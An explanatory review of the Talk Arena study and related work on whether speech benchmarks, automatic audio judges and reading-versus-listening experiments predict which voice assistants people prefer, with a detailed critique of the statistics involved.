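To find out how people used the site, Li and colleagues had a program group 1,000 requests by topic, then listened to 100 recordings and sorted them by hand. Half were knowledge questions, such as "What is galaxy?" Another 17% asked for advice, 16% were chat and 10% asked the system to do a task, such as summarizing a book. The remaining 7% fitted none of these groups. People rarely asked about mathematics or programming, which are common in typed conversations but awkward to dictate.

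The paper classes 77% of the requests (knowledge, advice and tasks) as ones where people speak mainly because it is quicker than typing, and a transcript would usually contain everything the system needs. The figure comes from 100 recordings, so its margin of error is about eight percentage points. The classification is also based on the topic of a request, but a question about health can be asked in a worried voice, which a transcript would miss.

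Of the participants, 44.9% chose to give reasons for their preferences, and the team read 100 explanations of votes that were not ties.

| Reason | Share of explanations |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | 31% |
| Helpfulness | 24% |
| Reply in the right language | 12% |
| Accuracy | 11% |
| Human-likeness | 11% |

People generally preferred specific, in-depth answers. Complaints about helpfulness included refusals, such as a system declining to answer a question on the grounds that it was political. Some systems answered English questions in another language. Participants differed on how human-like a system should be, as one liked a friendly, inquisitive reply and another preferred a system that said it could not have opinions.

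None of the five reasons concerns whether the system recognized the speaker's mood, age or accent. This suggests that people voted mostly on qualities they would also look for in a reply to a typed question. Such abilities may still have influenced votes, because a participant can't tell from a text answer why a system misjudged a request.

### What the twenty benchmarks test

The benchmarks come from two existing collections, AudioBench and AIR-Bench. Five cover the speaker's state of mind: emotion (two datasets), humor, sarcasm, and the intent behind a command, such as setting an alarm. Seven cover the speaker's identity: gender and age (two each), accent, language, and whether two speakers are friends or relatives. The other eight cover the content of speech: transcription, spoken questions and spoken instructions (two each), recognizing named entities, and locating words in a recording.

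The team ran every test with three wordings of the prompt and averaged the results, since some audio models are sensitive to wording. Transcription scores are word error rates, for which lower is better. For short written answers, a program compared the reply with a reference answer. Most of the other tasks offer fixed options, and here the score is macro F1. For each possible answer, F1 combines precision (how often the system is right when it gives that answer) and recall (how many of the true cases it finds):

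$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer, so a rare answer counts as much as a common one. A system that always gives the same answer does worse on this measure than one that guesses at random. On a yes-or-no task with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" items, random guessing gets 50, while always answering "yes" gets an F1 of 67 for "yes" and zero for "no", or 33 on average.

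Many of the scores are no better than chance. The pipeline scored 32.8 on sarcasm and 31.4 on gender, about what it would get by repeating one answer. Eleven of the 14 tasks have a published chance level, and on six of those at least four of the six systems scored below it. On the humor and age tasks, all six did. When most systems fail a test, their ranking on it is a poor measure of their ability, so it is unlikely to predict user preference, whatever users cared about.

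### The rankings compared

Accent recognition came closest to the users' ranking, with the order GPT-4o, Gemini, the pipeline, DiVA, Typhoon and Qwen2-Audio. The first four systems are each two places from their user rank and the last two are each one place away, so the squared differences add up to 18 and ρ = 1 − 108/210 = 0.49. The two rankings agree on 10 of the 15 pairs and disagree on 5, which gives τ = (10 − 5)/15 = 0.33. A developer who used this benchmark to guess which of two systems users preferred would have been right two-thirds of the time.

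The other correlations below are calculated from the published scores in the same way, with datasets averaged by task.

| Task | Pipeline's place among the six | GPT-4o's place among the six | ρ with user ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accent | 3 | 1 | 0.49 |
| Emotion | 4 | 1 | 0.49 |
| Humor | 4 | 2 (tied) | 0.29 |
| Age | 4 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Language | 4 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Intent | 4 | 2 | 0.09 |
| Spoken questions | 4 | 1 | −0.09 |
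| Locating words | 4 | 2 | −0.09 |
| Friends or relatives | 5 | 1 | −0.20 |
| Transcription | 4 | 3 | −0.31 |
| Spoken instructions | 6 | 3 | −0.49 |
| Sarcasm | 6 | 1 | −0.54 |
| Gender | 4 | 6 | −0.71 |
| Named entities | 6 | 3 | −0.89 |

More of the correlations are negative than positive, and they average about −0.1. The strongest correlation is negative and comes from the named entities task, where the ranking of the systems was almost the reverse of the users' ranking.

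Much of the disagreement is over where the pipeline ranks. Users liked it best, but it came third on accent and fourth or lower on everything else. A benchmark that ranks the users' favorite fourth can't reach a ρ above 0.66, even if it puts the other five systems in the same order as users did. Excluding the pipeline raises the correlation for emotion from 0.49 to 0.70, but with only five systems, a correlation that high could easily arise by chance.

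An appendix to the paper uses a different measure of agreement, a distance that focuses on the top of each ranking. By that measure, a dataset on age, not accent, is closest to the users' ranking, at 0.20. If this distance were the ordinary share of pairs in the wrong order, 0.20 would correspond to a τ of 0.6. That is above the stated maximum of 0.33, so the two results can't be on the same scale.

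### What six systems can show

The highest correlation, 0.49, is far below the 0.89 needed for statistical significance with six systems, and its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.53 to 0.93. The true correlation could plausibly be moderately negative, zero, or stronger than the 0.83 found for MMLU with text models. *Putting HUMANS first* (Gan, Held and Yang) later reported a correlation of 0.85 on seven speech systems, which also falls within this interval. The Talk Arena study found no strong correlation, but it can't rule one out.

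More votes on the same six systems would not have helped much. Even if a speech benchmark had a true correlation of 0.83, a study of six systems would produce a significant result only about a third of the time, and a correlation of 0.49 or lower about one time in eight. The team would have needed about 18 systems for a correlation of 0.49 to be significant.

The study found no good benchmark among the twenty, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if the results were independent. Twenty independent benchmarks as good as MMLU would practically never all score 0.49 or less. These results are far from independent because every comparison uses the same six systems and the same user ranking, so a single surprise, such as the popularity of the pipeline, lowers nearly all the correlations together. GPT-4o beat the pipeline on 13 of the 14 tasks, and Gemini beat it on 12.

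The low maximum is a sign of this overlap. A random ranking of six systems has a ρ above 0.49 with any given ranking about 15% of the time. Twenty independent benchmarks that ranked the systems at random would therefore produce about three correlations above 0.49, with only about a 4% chance of producing none. The speech benchmarks produced none, most likely because they share many disagreements with users.

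The twenty results together are still stronger evidence than any one of them. The median correlation is −0.09, with an approximate interval from −0.84 to 0.78, so the typical benchmark in this set probably does not predict preference as well as MMLU did for text models. The evidence that the few benchmarks at the top of the table predict worse than MMLU did is much weaker. All these intervals are calculated as if the six systems were a random sample, but the team chose them for their benchmark scores.

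### Combining the benchmarks in a regression

Several benchmarks together might predict votes that no single one can. Li and colleagues tested this with a mixed-effects logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a user prefers system B to system A from the differences in their benchmark scores. They left out ties and computed a normalized difference for each benchmark k:

$$d_k=\frac{s_B^k-s_A^k}{|s_A^k|+|s_B^k|}.$$

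Here s is a system's score. Dividing the difference between two scores by their sum puts percentages and error rates on a common scale, but it also magnifies differences between low scores. On age, GPT-4o's 12.2 and Typhoon's 5.0 give a normalized difference of 0.42. On spoken instructions, GPT-4o's 64.0 and the pipeline's 54.4 give only 0.08, although the gap in points is larger.

The next step was to remove benchmarks that the others could predict. The usual measure of this is the variance inflation factor,

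$$\mathrm{VIF}_k=\frac{1}{1-R_k^2},$$

where R² is the share of the variation in benchmark k that the other benchmarks account for. The team removed benchmarks with a factor above 10, which means that the others accounted for more than 90%. Five predictors remained: transcription (the average of two datasets), named entities, one dataset on age, one on gender, and Public-SG-Speech, a set of spoken questions.

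In its simplest form, the regression is then

$$\log\frac{P(B\text{ preferred})}{P(A\text{ preferred})}=\sum_{k=1}^{5}\beta_k d_k+u_B-u_A.$$

The β coefficients are the fixed effects, which are the same for all the systems. Each measures how strongly a difference in one benchmark is associated with preference when the other four differences stay the same. The u terms are the random effects, one for each system, and they capture whatever affects a system's popularity apart from its benchmark scores, such as its writing style. The regression treats them as draws from a bell curve centered on zero, as if the six systems were a sample from a larger population.

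The fit had a marginal R² of 0.30 and a conditional R² of 0.99. *Extension of Nakagawa & Schielzeth's R2GLMM to random slopes models* defines *marginal* R² as the share of the variance that the fixed effects explain, and *conditional* R² as the share that fixed and random effects explain together. The benchmarks therefore account for 30% of the variance and the identity of the systems for another 69%, which leaves 1% unexplained. Li and colleagues conclude that current speech benchmarks have limited power to predict user preferences.

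These shares can't refer to single votes. In a logistic regression on single votes, the randomness of each vote normally has a variance of π²/3, or about 3.3. For that variance to be only 1% of the total, users would have to be almost unanimous about nearly every pair, but even the best and worst systems were not that far apart. The R² values may describe win rates averaged over each pair. Either way, an R² of 0.30 doesn't mean that the benchmarks predict 30% of votes correctly.

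#### Why five benchmarks can fit any ranking of six systems

The small number of systems limits this analysis even more than the simple correlations. Six systems have only five independent differences in score, just as the four Llama 2 models in the study by Schaeffer and colleagues had only three. Once a regression contains five unrelated benchmarks, every further benchmark is close to a weighted sum of them, and would be exactly that if the normalization did not distort the differences slightly. At most about five predictors could therefore have passed the overlap filter, whatever the benchmarks measured. The team removed 14 datasets at this stage, but that does not show that a sarcasm test and an accent test measure the same ability.

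For the same reason, a regression on five benchmarks can reproduce almost any set of user ratings for six systems, and five columns of random numbers would do about as well. How much the regression attributes to the benchmarks rather than to system identity then depends on fitting details that the paper doesn't report, so the 0.30 is not a reliable estimate of what the benchmarks can predict. A better test would fit the weights on some systems and predict the ratings of others, but that would require many more than six systems.

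The thousands of votes can also make the coefficients look more certain than they are. Harrison, Donaldson and colleagues (2018), in *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology*, describe the same problem in experiments that treat whole clutches of chicks differently. Chicks in one clutch are not independent tests of the treatment, and counting them as such is pseudoreplication. Talk Arena's votes are like the chicks and its systems like the clutches, because a system's benchmark scores are the same in every vote. Random effects are a sensible remedy, but Harrison and colleagues recommend at least five groups for a robust estimate of their variance, and Talk Arena barely meets that minimum. Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022), in *Fixed or random?*, also warn that the estimate can be imprecise when there are few groups.

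At least one coefficient was unstable. When Li and colleagues repeated the analysis without random effects, the coefficient for transcription changed from negative to positive.

### The two benchmarks with positive effects

Only two of the five predictors had a significant positive effect in the mixed regression. Public-SG-Speech had a coefficient of 0.167, and the age dataset from the Common Voice collection had a coefficient of 0.314. If the team did not rescale the differences, even the largest possible gap, a difference of 1, would raise the chance of being preferred from 50% to only 58% for the age test and 54% for Public-SG-Speech.

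The result for spoken questions is plausible. Half of the requests on Talk Arena were knowledge questions, and the questions in Public-SG-Speech were written from transcripts, so a system can answer them from the words alone. But the benchmark does not predict preference by itself. It ranks eighth from the bottom of the 20 datasets in the paper's chart of rank correlations, below one with a τ of −0.20. Its coefficient becomes positive only when the regression holds the other four benchmarks fixed, which is a fragile basis for a conclusion about six systems.

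The age result does not show that users value a system that can tell how old they are. All six systems did worse than chance on this test, so their scores are no evidence that any of them had the skill. The systems' average macro F1 over the two age datasets ranged from 5.0 to 12.3, and guessing habits alone could produce scores in that range. If there were seven equally common age groups, a system that always named the same group would score 3.6. One that guessed at random would score 6.3 if it chose between two groups, 10.4 among four, and 14.3 among all seven.

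A higher score could therefore mean that a system spreads its guesses over more age groups. Li and colleagues suspect that the test captures systematic biases in the systems' behavior. Willingness to guess could also matter, since refusing to state someone's age would count as a wrong answer. If any such habit happened to be more common among the popular systems, it would give the test a positive coefficient. The normalization makes this worse by turning small differences between very low scores into large ones.

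### Who took part and what they could judge

Li and colleagues recruited only in the United States, so the votes mainly reflect how well the systems handle English. They note that this works against Typhoon and Qwen2-Audio, which sometimes replied in Thai or Chinese. English speakers are right to mark down such replies, but people who speak Thai or Chinese might have ranked the systems quite differently. The benchmark on identifying a spoken language did little to predict the problem. Li and colleagues describe the benchmark's ranking as relatively similar to the users', but the correlation is only 0.14, and recognizing a language is a different skill from replying in it.

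The participants were also paid to talk to the systems, and each request stood alone. They probably tried whatever came to mind first. Li and colleagues expect people to speak more naturally and with more emotion once they get used to such a system. They also think the short test put GPT-4o and Gemini at a disadvantage because their developers designed them for longer use. The study has no data on longer use to test these ideas.

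All replies appeared as text, so differences in voice quality couldn't affect the comparison between a pipeline and audio models. But of the six systems, only GPT-4o was also tuned to reply in speech, where a short, conversational answer may work better than on a screen. People most often cited the level of detail as the reason for their votes, so GPT-4o's third place may partly reflect a style meant for listening. The votes don't measure how the systems would rank if people heard the answers.

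## Why a result for text need not hold for speech

The Talk Arena study compared only six systems, so its low correlations may be due to chance. If the correlations really are low, some difference between typed and spoken use must explain them. People may make different requests when they speak, and speech benchmarks may test skills that those requests don't need. Either could have lowered the correlations. Two other differences matter for any assistant that talks, though they can't explain the Talk Arena result because participants read the answers on a screen. People may judge an answer differently when they hear it, and a voice has qualities that a text score doesn't measure.

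### Different requests

Talk Arena's users rarely asked about mathematics or programming, but many speech benchmarks consist of written questions read aloud. *VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024) was designed to test voice assistants with real and synthetic speech from varied speakers and surroundings, but its questions come largely from text benchmarks, including MMLU and AlpacaEval. Its score depends on the text of the reply, as *VoiceAssistant-Eval* (2025) also points out.

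In *WildSpeech-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that benchmarks such as VoiceBench include requests people wouldn't speak to an assistant. One VoiceBench request is for a film review written entirely in lower-case letters, which makes no difference to a listener. For their own benchmark, they took English requests of fewer than 50 words from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Two language models then rated how common and how difficult each request was, and people removed those unsuited to speech. This left 1,000 general requests. The team added 100 recordings that test features of speech such as stress and stuttering.

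This is closer to spoken use, but people typed all the general requests. The team also kept only fairly difficult ones and removed some requests for information to balance the categories, although half of Talk Arena's requests were knowledge questions.

A mismatch between test questions and user requests lowers the correlation only if it changes the order of the models. Few people type multiple-choice questions into a chatbot, yet MMLU still correlated with Chatbot Arena at 0.83, so a mismatch alone is not enough to explain a low correlation.

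Easy requests could weaken the agreement between benchmarks and user preference in speech. Talk Arena's users preferred the pipeline built on Llama 3 8B to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose text versions do much better than Llama 3 8B on written tests, so written MMLU would probably have predicted these votes badly. A small model knows enough to answer a simple knowledge question, and users may then decide by style or level of detail. Arena-Hard found that easy prompts weaken the agreement for text as well, using random prompts from WildChat. GPT-4o also tends to answer briefly for listeners, which could also explain the order, and the Talk Arena votes can't separate the two causes.

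### Different skills

A system could answer most requests on Talk Arena from a transcript alone, so it could fail the tests of emotion, age or accent without users noticing.

The WildSpeech-Bench results show how a system's performance on such skills can differ from its general quality. GPT-4o mini scored transcripts of the spoken replies from 1 to 10. The general score below is the average across the benchmark's four categories of ordinary requests. The pipeline transcribes the request with Whisper, answers with a small Qwen model and reads the answer aloud.

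| System | General | Stress | Tone | Pauses | Stuttering | Similar-sounding words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Audio | 6.38 | 5.15 | 5.85 | 4.95 | 7.32 | 6.80 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.16 | 3.12 | 4.13 | 3.45 | 5.82 | 5.78 |
| Pipeline | 5.31 | 2.95 | 4.12 | 4.10 | 7.03 | 6.00 |
| MiniCPM-o | 5.16 | 3.20 | 4.77 | 3.65 | 6.78 | 5.50 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 5.10 | 3.82 | 4.37 | 3.68 | 5.60 | 5.10 |

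The pipeline came last on stress and tone, which a transcript does not record, but second on the other three features. Qwen2.5-Omni came second on general requests and last on the speech features overall. The five feature scores come from only 100 recordings in total, so small differences mean little. Still, a test of tone would rank the pipeline last even if most users never made requests that depended on tone.

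Speech skills may also have less in common with one another than text skills do. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the voice AI company Hume AI, reports human ratings of 31 configurations of text-to-speech systems, which read a given text aloud. No configuration was in the top five on all seven dimensions. Gemini 3.1 Flash led on acting and expressiveness, while the small open model Kokoro led on keeping its voice stable over long passages. Text benchmarks tend to agree with one another, although they also often disagree about the top few models. The ratings also cover only reading aloud, which is just part of what a voice assistant does.

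The skills explanation does not account for all of the Talk Arena result. Transcribing speech and following spoken instructions are clearly useful for answering spoken requests, yet scores on tests of these skills also correlated negatively with the votes.

### Different judgments of the same words

In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) tested whether people prefer the same answers when listening as when reading. They took 100 exchanges from PRISM, a collection of conversations between people and 21 language models. Each exchange had two replies, and they converted both to speech with Kokoro, a text-to-speech model.

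The researchers randomly assigned participants in the United States to read or listen to replies. After they excluded those who failed an attention check, 94 raters remained, and each judged up to 20 exchanges. Both groups read the earlier conversation and then got the replies one at a time. Listeners had to play each reply in full before they could replay it. Participants rated each reply on a slider from 1 to 100 and then chose a winner or declared a tie.

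Single ratings were unreliable in both groups. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between replies, was 0.312 for one listener and 0.241 for one reader. If r is this figure for one rater, the reliability of an average over k raters is

$$r_k=\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

The values below are calculated with this formula.

| Raters per reply | Listeners | Readers |
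|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

By the usual thresholds, three or four raters give moderate reliability and about nine give good or nearly good reliability. The difference in reliability between listeners and readers is not statistically significant, so there is no clear evidence that listening made the ratings noisier.

But when Broukhim and colleagues averaged about nine ratings per reply, the two groups preferred the same reply in only 53 of the 100 exchanges, close to the 50 expected by chance.

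Even groups with identical tastes would sometimes disagree, because the averages contain random error. If the gaps between paired replies were as reliable as the ratings themselves (0.806 for listeners and 0.738 for readers) and followed a bell curve, the expected agreement would be

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{0.806\times 0.738}\approx 78\%.$$

This is probably too high, because two replies to the same question tend to be more alike than replies to different questions, which makes the gap between them harder to measure. Still, random error would have to be much larger than this to explain an agreement of 53%.

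The average also hides how much agreement depended on context. The same reply won in both groups 65% of the time when the last message made sense on its own, but 32% of the time when it depended on the previous turn. There is no obvious reason for readers and listeners to prefer opposite replies when the message depended on the previous turn, so part of that low figure is probably due to chance. Talk Arena's requests all stood alone, so 65% is the better guide to how its votes might have changed if users had heard the answers.

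These percentages are for single exchanges, not rankings of systems. Readers and listeners could disagree about many answers and still rank systems in much the same order, as AlpacaEval's judge and human raters did, provided their disagreements didn't favor particular systems. But listeners might consistently rate a system lower than readers do if it writes lists and tables that are tedious to hear.

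The replies were also written to be read on a screen. A system designed for speech would phrase them differently, so the experiment mainly tests the common practice of converting text data into audio. Developers who do this can't assume that listeners will prefer the same reply as readers.

Raters also gave the second reply about 2.6 points more than the first. This order effect was similar for readers and listeners, since both got the replies one after the other. A text arena can reduce it by showing the replies side by side, but a speech arena has to play them in sequence. It can randomize the order so that no system benefits, though the order effect still adds some noise to each vote.

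When listeners picked a winner, their ratings of the two replies also differed by less than readers' ratings did, 27.9 points on average compared with 41.7. A developer who used text ratings to set the minimum difference for a win would therefore count too many spoken preferences as ties.

### Carrying a length correction over to speech

Both groups gave longer replies higher ratings, but length mattered less to listeners. The same increase in length added 4.9 points for readers and 3.5 for listeners. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.045) and may depend on the test conditions. In follow-up tests on 30 exchanges, the effect on listeners ranged from 1.8 to 6.7 points across four voices, and it was close to zero when participants also heard the earlier conversation instead of reading it.

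Other listeners also showed a modest preference for length. In *MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025), people who compared spoken replies chose the longer one 56.5% of the time. The preference was stronger for text, at 64% among AlpacaEval's crowd workers and 72% among voters in *RSI Arena*, though the systems and the differences in length were not the same.

A length correction fitted to text judgments would therefore probably overcorrect spoken ones. In the earlier invented example, a model whose answer was one standard deviation longer than the baseline's won 55% of text comparisons, or 40% after the correction. If listeners cared 28% less about length, as in the reading and listening experiment, the model would win 51% of spoken comparisons. A correction fitted to those spoken comparisons would lower this to 40%, but the correction fitted to text would lower it to 36%.

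The target length is a bigger problem. AlpacaEval uses the length of GPT-4 Turbo's answers as its standard, and they average 364 words. The main voice in the experiment speaks about 158 words per minute, so an answer of that length takes 2.3 minutes to hear. Few people want to listen that long for the answer to a simple question, so a speech version needs a shorter baseline.

The length correction may also need a different shape for speech. AlpacaEval's length term can only rise or only fall as answers get longer. Listeners may prefer a fuller answer up to a point and then lose patience, which would require a curve that rises and then falls. Including length in a regression can carry over to speech, but the coefficient, the baseline and perhaps the curve have to come from data from listeners.

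Zhang and colleagues simply told their LLM judge not to favor long replies. Their scores agreed better with human experts than scores from VoiceBench's method did. But they also added checklists for individual requests and scored three transcriptions of each reply, so the better agreement was not all due to the instruction about length.

### What a text score leaves out

A spoken reply has a tone of voice, arrives after some delay, and may interrupt the user or be interrupted. None of this affects a text score. The quality of the voice may also affect how people rate the content. Participants in the listening experiment rated content and audio quality separately, and when they rated audio quality one standard deviation higher, their content rating was 7.8 points higher on average. This is a correlation, and a good answer may also make a voice seem better.

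*Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao et al., 2026) reports a Turing test of nine speech-to-speech systems. The researchers recorded people talking with the systems, mostly for 20 to 60 seconds, and mixed in human conversations and synthetic ones. In 2,968 judgments, 397 participants decided whether the second speaker was a person or a machine. In English, they judged the best system to be human 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real people. Annotators rated the systems close to humans on memory and logic, but clearly worse on rhythm, intonation and emotion. The systems were also too formal and too eager to agree.

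The team compared the pass rates with reasoning accuracy on MMAU-Pro, a test of understanding speech, music and other sounds. They found a Pearson correlation of 0.05 and concluded that reasoning ability is nearly unrelated to human-likeness. But this correlation covers only four systems, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.96 to 0.96, so the data are consistent with almost any relationship between the two. The published pass rates give a correlation of −0.41 for English and 0.14 for Chinese.

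People also do not necessarily prefer the assistant that sounds most human. MTalk-Bench included replies recorded by people in its comparisons, and listeners ranked these below four of the ten AI systems. Talk Arena's users disagreed about how human-like an assistant should be. A reasoning test could therefore predict which assistant people prefer even if it does not predict which one passes a Turing test.

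The Turing test also does not show how much delay and turn-taking matter, though delay and interruptions probably affect how much people like a voice assistant. The researchers evened out the pauses in all recordings and removed many human conversations with interruptions, so that neither would reveal which speakers were machines.

Some evaluations compare only the voice. *HeyGen Voice* (2026), a report on a voice-cloning system, describes Artificial Analysis's public Speech Arena, where people hear two systems read the same script and vote for one. Because the words are identical, a test of knowledge or reasoning could predict the votes only if its scores tracked the quality of delivery. In an arena for voice assistants, voters would have to judge both the answer and the voice, and the results would depend on how much weight they gave to each.

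### Automatic judges of spoken replies

Some automatic evaluations of speech do agree well with people. *Audio Judge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used a large audio model to listen to two replies and choose the better one, much as AlpacaEval's judge does with text. It tested this method on 13 systems with 82 spoken tasks, such as telling a bedtime story in a whisper, and compared the model's choices with 508 judgments from four annotators.

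The best setup used Gemini 2.5 Flash three times, to judge the words, the delivery and the sound quality separately, and took a majority vote. Its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.91 with the human ranking (95% confidence interval about 0.72 to 0.97). That is clearly strong agreement, but 0.91 was the highest correlation among eight setups, and the lowest was 0.73. The systems ranged from weak open models to GPT-4o, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

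A second test gave a correlation of 0.93 but is weaker evidence about listeners. The team converted 1,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena into speech and checked the audio judge against the original votes, which people had cast after reading the answers. The judge could predict readers' preferences from the audio, but it may not predict listeners' preferences as well, because readers and listeners often disagreed in the experiment by Broukhim and colleagues.

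Audio judges can rank systems well and still miss basic features of a recording. With simple instructions, GPT-4o-Audio identified the faster of two recordings only 46.9% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, while people were right 77.8% of the time. Manakul and colleagues also found that the judges favored longer replies when people had called a tie, and that some favored whichever reply came first.

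The results in MTalk-Bench are weaker. Ten systems took part in multi-turn spoken conversations, and listeners cast 1,602 valid votes on pairs of replies. Three audio models judged the same systems by comparing pairs and scoring single replies against a list of criteria. The Spearman correlations below, calculated from the published scores, measure agreement with the listeners' head-to-head ranking. Two columns leave out Moshi and AnyGPT, the weakest systems.

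| Judge | Pairs, all ten systems | Pairs, top eight | Criteria, all ten systems | Criteria, top eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.47 | −0.02 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.36 |

Much of the agreement comes from the two systems that everybody ranked last. Every correlation falls when they are removed, as correlations for text benchmarks do when the models are close in ability. Eight systems are too few for precise figures, but Du and colleagues also found that judges agreed with people mainly when one system was much better than the other.

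The judges did especially badly on sounds other than words. Their agreement with people on these sounds fell to nearly zero when they worked from the recordings, but the correlation was often above 0.85 when the team gave them transcripts with notes such as "laughs". The judges could apparently assess a laugh or a background noise from a description, but often failed to detect it or interpret it correctly in the recording.

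Ayllon and colleagues also found human preferences easier to predict when a judge had something definite to check. Seven audio models rated text-to-speech recordings, and they agreed with people most on tasks with a known answer, such as whether the voice had read a number correctly. On expressiveness, the average correlation was 0.47, but it fell to 0.25 without the tests that stated the intended emotion or made it obvious from the text. Agreement was also low on acting, sound quality and whether a voice still sounded like the same person. Text benchmarks can't measure these qualities either, so judging them still requires human listeners.

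Narrower speech tasks give a similarly mixed picture:

- *REAL* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.96 between predicted and human win rates for text-to-speech, but over only four systems. The judge ranked all four correctly and still underestimated one system's win rate by 14.6 percentage points.
- In speech enhancement, which removes noise from recordings, developers often use programs that predict listeners' average quality rating. *How Reliable Are Predicted MOS for Reproducing Human System-Level Preferences* (2026) found that even the best of six such programs, on its best dataset, got about 23% of the comparisons between systems wrong.
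- For expressive speech translation, *STEB* (2026) found a significant correlation with human ratings only for a judge that worked from summaries. Judges that scored the audio directly, or worked from captions, had none.

Automatic judges can therefore replace listeners in some comparisons, especially between systems of very different quality. But nearly all of this evidence concerns judges that imitate human ratings, as AlpacaEval's does. It doesn't show whether a test with an answer key, such as MMLU, would predict which voice assistants people prefer.

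### A study that could separate the explanations

To find out why the Talk Arena correlations were low, researchers would need to test at least twenty speech systems. They would give each system an MMLU-style test in writing and the same test aloud, and collect votes from live users who spoke their own requests. Adding the existing tests of emotion, age and accent would show whether a test's content matters more than whether its questions are written or spoken.

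Each explanation predicts a different pattern of correlations with the votes:

| Explanation | Written test | Same test spoken | Emotion, age and accent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six systems were too few | High | High | High |
| The benchmarks tested the wrong skills | High | High | Low |
| Systems often misheard the request | Lower | High | Uncertain |
| People want something different when they speak | Low | Low | Uncertain |

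The last explanation needs a further check, because a low correlation could also mean that the written test is poor. The researchers could collect votes on typed requests to the same systems. If the test predicted those votes but not the votes on spoken requests, the likely cause would be the change from typing to speaking.

With twenty systems, a correlation above about 0.45 would be statistically significant. A measured correlation of 0.83 would have a confidence interval from about 0.60 to 0.93, which excludes 0.49, the best result on Talk Arena. The systems should cover a wide range of ability, and the researchers should report separate results for close competitors. Some systems should share a language model, such as a pipeline and an audio model built on the same version of Llama, so that the researchers could separate how well a system processes spoken input from how well it answers.

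Zhang and colleagues found that transcription can lose the letter of a multiple-choice answer. In one case, a system said "C. a town", and the transcript read "see a town". The spoken test could avoid this by scoring the full answer rather than the letter. The researchers could also randomly assign users to read or hear the replies, which would show whether listening changes the ranking of systems as well as the choice between two answers.
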